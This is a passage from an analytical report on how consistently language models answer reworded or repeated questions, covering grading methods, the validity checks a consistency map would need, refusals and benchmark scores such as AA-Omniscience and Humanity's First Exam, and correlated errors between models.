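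The older way to grade answers uses fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, without using a written reply. For free text, the program may look for an answer in a set format, in which case it marks a correct answer in an unexpected form as wrong. The newer way is to give another language model the question and ask it whether the reply matches the correct answer.

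Under the older scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 versions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language model as grader, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between rankings of the four open models under different instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave equally stable results, so the grader doesn't have to be a language model.

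*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) supports part of this argument. It found that scores rose by 5 to 9 points when only the correct option was given several alternative wordings and the most probable one counted. Scoring by probability had partly measured how natural the options' wording was for the model.

But Hua and colleagues mostly measured average accuracy, which can stay level while individual answers change in both directions. Their own check shows this. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions.

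| Benchmark | Questions with the same grade under all 12 versions |
|---|---:|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |

Twelve matching grades is a strict standard, but nearly half of the GPQA questions failed that standard. People did the grading, so faulty answer matching can't be the reason. The high figure for SimpleQA is less reassuring than it looks, because most of those matching grades were probably "wrong" every time. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered only 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly when Faghih and colleagues tested it.

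Hua and colleagues varied the instructions and format around a question, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself and graded factual answers by meaning. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA fell by less than one point across the rewordings, but 30% of the questions received more than one grade. The smallest Qwen3 models were less stable than larger ones, and step-by-step reasoning reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

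The scoring argument is convincing for large swings in average accuracy but much weaker for changes in individual answers. Consistency maps are built from individual answers, so there is something real for them to measure. But the graders need to compare meanings, or subjects with short, standard answers will look more consistent than subjects with long ones.

### What a map would have to pass

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers measure traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests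 to compare results.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "convergent validity" to mean that different measures of one thing agree, and "discriminant validity" to mean that they agree more with each other than with measures of something else. By these standards, a consistency map should resemble a map from another consistency test more than it resembles a chart of question length or of how often the model answers yes.

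A map should pass four checks. The scores below are invented and describe one model. The first three columns of numbers are for a paraphrase test, and the fourth is for a test of logically related answers.

| Subject | Half of the items | Other half | Repeat run | Different test | Errors on new questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Geography | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 8% |
| Chemistry | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 5% |
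| Law | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 31% |
| Medicine | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 11% |
| Music | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 19% |

The two halves rank the subjects in the same order, so the order doesn't depend on which questions were chosen. Questions about the same fact must stay in the same half, or the halves will agree because they share facts. The repeat run also gives the same order, so random variation in the answers doesn't explain it either.

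The paraphrase map fails the other checks. Its rank correlation with the different test is 0.30. Law is third when the questions are reworded but last when the answers have to fit together, which is what a settled but mistaken set of beliefs would produce. The ranking of subjects by errors on new questions is also closer to the different test, with a rank correlation of 0.90, than to the paraphrase map, with 0.60. A real study would need more subjects, since with five even 0.90 isn't statistically significant.

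Passing the first two checks is necessary because noise limits how well a score can predict anything. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a measure with a reliability of 0.40 can't be expected to correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with a perfectly measured outcome. Researchers can estimate reliability from the correlation r between two halves of a test with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), which corrects for each half being shorter than the whole. If the halves correlate at 0.60, the estimated reliability is 0.75 and the maximum expected correlation is about 0.87.

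In the clinical study of 49 medical concepts, most of the variation in consistency scores looked like noise. Only about 18% of the variance (1 − 0.19²/0.21²) is left for real differences, which gives a low ceiling of about 0.43.

High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, though. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire with a Spearman–Brown reliability of about 0.93 or higher and correlations between repeat runs of 0.965 or higher. The models described themselves very consistently, but as the title indicates, their descriptions didn't match their behavior.

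Researchers disagree about what should count as validity. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three accounts. The first requires the score to correlate with other measures as a theory predicts, the second requires evidence for a particular interpretation and use of the score, and the third requires the trait to exist and to cause the scores. The second is the most practical for someone deciding where to rely on a model, and under it the most important check is whether the scores predict the model's errors.

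### What published maps have passed

No published map of consistency by subject appears to have passed all four checks.

In IBM's map, the poor result for music genres held across models, but every model answered the same questions, so the questions could be the cause. KonTest offers a limited comparison between kinds of test, in which its two subjects swapped ranks, possibly by chance. ConsistencyAI does not include a repeat run.

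The clinical study comes closest to a full set of checks. Its results for single cases were stable when repeated, but it failed to predict which concepts a model would make more mistakes on, perhaps because the data were too noisy.

Two other results are partial successes. The trend line from the sports leagues held up on new runs, but this was closer to a repeat than to a test on new questions. The group-level scores from Shi and colleagues predicted accuracy on new forms of question, but those questions covered the same facts, and the scores came from the model's internal states. A map based on the model's answers would still need its own test.

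### Why maps expire

A map describes one version of a model with one set of settings. Developers retrain models, change their default instructions and sometimes replace a model without changing its name. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists these silent updates among the causes of unstable results, and treats stability across versions as a separate check with no equivalent in tests of people. An update that improves a model's medical answers can also change its answers about law, so the old map may be wrong even in subjects the developer didn't intend to change.

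A useful map therefore needs a date, the exact model version and the settings. Researchers can keep a fixed set of questions for each subject and repeat them at intervals. If the scores change more than they did between two runs on the same version, researchers need to redo the map. This works only while the developer keeps the model available. The questions should stay private, because a developer may train on published ones, deliberately or not. Bean and colleagues recommend a held-out set for this reason.

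### Higher scores without more knowledge

Developers can train a model to repeat its own answers, just as they can train it to accept them, and neither requires new facts. Suppose a model gives its most common answer to each of 100 questions 70% of the time and each of two other answers 15% of the time. The most common answer is right on 60 questions, and one of the other two is right on the remaining 40. Training then makes the model give its most common answer every time.

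| | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement between two answers | 54% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 48% | 60% |
| Questions where the favorite answer is right | 60 | 60 |
| Questions that are always answered wrongly | 0 | 40 |

Accuracy improves, but only to what a majority vote would have achieved before. The 40 wrong answers have become what Tan and colleagues call self-consistent errors, which a consistency test can't detect.

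*PSF-Med*, for example, tested several ways of training a medical image model to stop changing its answers when a question was reworded. The broadest method gave the fewest changes, but the model's accuracy on X-rays from a different collection was 40.0%, compared with 82.1% for a narrower method. The paper suggests that the broader training taught the model patterns in the text instead of a stable reading of the images. One way to check is to remove the image and see whether the answers stay the same, which would suggest that the model may not have been using it.

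Prompting techniques can mislead in a similar way. Faghih and colleagues had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, which raised the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models. For GPT-3.5, correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because the model declined to answer far less often. GPT-4.1 gained 2.4 points of accuracy with almost no increase in wrong answers. To tell such cases apart, researchers need to report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, and to use a kind of test that the developer didn't train on.

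## How models compare

To compare two models fairly, researchers have to give both the same questions, in the same wordings and with the same number of repeats, and use the same grader. They also have to match the settings. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, normally sets a temperature of 0.6 for reasoning models and 0 for the rest. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but it would make a consistency test unfair to reasoning models, because the higher temperature would make their answers vary more. Upgrading a grader can also distort comparisons between old and new scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that upgrading its graders had raised scores slightly, though the rankings stayed much the same.

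Many current models also let the user choose how much the model reasons before answering. A score means little unless this setting is reported with it, because the setting can change which model scores higher.

### How refusals raise a score

Models differ in how readily they decline to answer, which can look like a difference in consistency. Suppose two models have identical knowledge of 100 questions. When either model answers a question twice, its answers agree 95% of the time on the 42 easy questions and 50% of the time on the 58 hard ones. Model A answers every question, while model B declines the hard ones.

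| Treatment of refusals | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave out the questions a model declined | 0.69 | 0.95 |
| Treat refusals as answers that match each other | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Use only the questions both models answered | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Model B looks much more consistent under the first two rules, although it knows nothing that model A doesn't. The third rule shows that they are equal on the questions they share, but it leaves out model A's unstable guesses on the rest. A comparison should therefore give both the score on shared questions and the percentage of questions each model attempted. Real models also differ in how many questions they attempt. When Artificial Analysis launched *AA-Omniscience*, its benchmark of 42 topics, one of the 36 models attempted only 42% of the questions, and the next lowest attempted 65%.

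### What AA-Omniscience measures

AA-Omniscience tests whether models answer correctly and whether they decline when they don't know. Models answer each question once, so the benchmark doesn't measure consistency, but researchers can use it to check a consistency map.

The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions in three stages:

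1. It drew facts from authoritative and, where possible, recent sources.
2. It revised questions that were ambiguous or that depended on one document. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.
3. It removed questions that it couldn't repair, along with those that were too similar or too easy. Models from several developers served as a test of difficulty.

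The models answer without web search or other tools. They are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model, originally Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each response with the reference answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and an admission of ignorance as not attempted.

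The main score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Partial answers and refusals count only in the denominator. The score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it refuses every question. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth at the launch in November 2025.

The benchmark also reports accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, and a hallucination rate:

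incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. It can be very different from the share of a model's answers that are wrong. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures and leave out partial answers.

| Model at launch | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right when it gave a definite answer |
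|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 54% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 42% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate because it declined to answer so often. When it did answer, it was about as accurate as GPT-5.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest main score, 4.8, and GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 were the only other models to score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus also came first in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics.

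The last column of the table is the most useful of these measures for checking a consistency map, because it shows how often a reader can believe an answer. The best check would be to ask the model the same questions repeatedly, with the same instructions about declining to answer. With only six fields, though, the rank correlation between the two maps would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The 42 topics would give a stronger test, but the original version averaged only 143 questions per topic.

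Artificial Analysis ran the whole test ten times on some models and found that their overall scores barely changed. That justifies asking each question once to measure average performance, but individual answers could still have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right between runs.

### The position in December 2026

Scores are now much higher. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%, so about 87% of its definite answers are right. But when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time, instead of declining or answering partially.

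Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, ranks third at 8%. A model can therefore get a low rate by declining most questions, and the rate doesn't measure how many answers a model knows.

The 67 isn't comparable with the 4.8 from a year earlier because the test changed. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the questions that most models had mastered and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. It also switched the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version, so easier questions can't explain the rise. Models have clearly improved, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure by how much. In April 2026, Doroshenko listed a score of 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 on the original questions, which is a fairer sign of progress.

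The new question set can also change how fields compare within one model. If models had mastered more of the software questions than the law questions, removing the mastered ones would lower software scores more than law scores.

The published chart of the six fields shows which model is best in each field, but it also can't show which fields are harder. This is because Artificial Analysis rescales the scores within each field, so that the best model is green and the worst is red. If three models score 60, 40 and 20 in law and 90, 70 and 50 in health, the rescaled scores are 1, 0.5 and 0 in both fields, even though all three models do worse in law. Someone deciding whether to use a model for law at all would need the original scores.

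### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of reliability across models. It tested 18 models on much easier questions, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. These questions test elementary perception and reasoning, so the scores can't be used to measure subject knowledge.

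The researchers, all at Google, wrote questions that at least one of five leading models had failed at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each question, with different names, layouts or details, to form a family. The correct answer could change, but the task stayed the same. They kept a family only if at least three of four people had solved its original question, and they dropped families with ambiguous questions or faulty reference answers. Finally, they cut one variant from each remaining family. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and 58% of them include an image.

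Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score estimates the chance that a model gets a whole family right when it answers each of the four questions four times, which makes 16 answers. If c of the six answers to one question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score. A single mistake is expensive. If a model gets one question right five times out of six and the other three right every time, the family scores 5/15, or 33%.

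The first two columns of figures show results at the highest effort tested, and the last shows results at low effort.

| Model | Single try | All 16 right | All 16 right, low effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 74.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 63.1% |
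| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 65.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 61.1% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged only 86% on the strict score, which requires all 16 answers to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score. Claude Fable 5.2, the leader on AA-Omniscience, came ninth, so a model's rank on a test of factual knowledge is a poor guide to its reliability on simple tasks.

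The strict score combines consistency with accuracy, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time also fails. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly all of it came from such questions. In sets of four tries, it got at least one right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so it almost never switched between right and wrong answers.

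The strict scores would also be lower if errors were less concentrated. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly and independently, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time.

Reasoning effort changed the ranking of models. Gemini 4 Neon was the best of these models at low effort, and GPT-6.2 Astra fell behind its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Effort also changed which kind of task looked weakest for Gemini 4 Carbon. At high effort, it scored 97.5% on mathematics and algorithms and 69.9% on vision, but at low effort it scored 55.1% and 66.8%, respectively.

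These failure rates are higher than everyday use would produce, because the questions were selected for having already caused errors. They are also averages over very different tasks. Mistakes in visual perception made up about 73% of wrong answers, and the top nine models scored 83% to 97% on families of text questions.

### Are larger or newer models more consistent?

Several findings suggest that larger and newer models tend to be more consistent. In tests by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama's 70-billion-parameter model repeated its answers far more often than the 8-billion-parameter one. In Humanity's First Exam, the two lowest strict scores, 25.6% and 18.6%, came from small, fast models. Newer versions usually did better too. Claude Fable's score rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2, and Gemini Flash's rose from 44.7% in version 3.6 to 56.8% in version 3.8.

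The pattern has exceptions. Gemini 4 Neon scored higher than the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6%, compared with 63.0% for the higher-tier Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly and colleagues attribute the second result largely to refusals, which they count as failures. But when they counted refusals and other missing answers as correct for both models, Sonnet still led 70.0% to 67.4%. The margins of error are wide enough that the two may be equally reliable.

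Other kinds of test give less support to a general trend. IBM's map showed no clear advantage for larger or newer models, and Shi and colleagues' internal stability scores didn't rise steadily with model size. These studies measured different things, so they don't directly contradict the results for repeated answers.

The more important disagreement is about what extra consistency is worth. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The participants wrote their own prompts and asked each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. The table gives results for GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. Consistency here is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one.

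| Model | Average consistency | Most common answer is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the shared answer was wrong. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who asked, twice the share for mini. The participants hadn't recorded the exact versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison on 48 questions with fixed model versions. Consistency was again 0.89 for GPT-4.1 and 0.82 for mini, and each model was right on 48% of the questions. The nano figures come from a separate set of questions.

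Part of the extra consistency may come from the multiple-choice format. Ding found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a tendency to pick certain option positions. On AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, both models had an average consistency of 0.46. All the models in the main analysis are old and come from one company, although an exploratory check on three Claude models found similar overconfidence in the largest one.

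Accuracy can also rise when consistency doesn't. When GPT-4.1 mini worked through the GPQA questions step by step, its most common answer was right 58% of the time, up from 52%, while its consistency stayed at about 0.80.

Larger and newer models usually repeat their answers more often, but exceptions are common enough that researchers need to test each model. A higher consistency score can also mean that a model repeats its wrong answers more often, as Zheng and colleagues found across 26 earlier models. In AA-Omniscience, larger open models tend to know more facts, but they aren't reliably better at declining to answer when they don't know one.

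### When different models agree

When two models give the same answer, the second is good confirmation of the first only if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choices.

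Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or used the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. This may explain why KonTest found so little overlap among four weak models from 2023 and 2024. As models improve, agreement between them may reveal less about their remaining mistakes.

Some of this overlap has causes other than a shared false belief. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and an error in the answer key would make correct models appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same option. Specialists should check the key for questions like these before treating the models' answers as errors. Kelly and colleagues audited their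 questions and still found that failures were concentrated on particular ones. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on true and false statements. They write the chance that two models both accept a false statement as

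p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false statements and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent mistakes would produce, and the second is the extra overlap.

If two models each accept 25% of false statements and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 13.0% of false statements. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each error rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%, so a modest gain in accuracy reduces shared errors more than using a more varied pair.

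Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of this size when they used classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal states. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Shared acceptance of false statements fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Adding more models also has limited value. The paper cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models, acting as judges, provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

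The value of agreement also depends on how well models know the subject. The table shows how often an answer is right when two equally accurate models both choose it on a four-option question. The last column assumes an error correlation of 0.3 and, as in the MMLU results, a 60% chance that two wrong answers match.

| Accuracy of each model | One model's answer is right | Agreed answer is right, independent errors | Agreed answer is right, shared errors |
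|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 63% |

In the stronger subject, shared errors raise the error rate among answers the models agree on from 2% to 7%. In the weaker subject, more than a third of these answers are wrong. Agreement is therefore the least reliable sign of a correct answer in the subjects where users most need a second opinion.

Logical checks can expose some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each statement with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Exactly one is true, so if two models accept both, they have made the same mistake. In the worst cases, up to 37% of the statements that two models' written answers both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were false. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because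 those answers are consistent.
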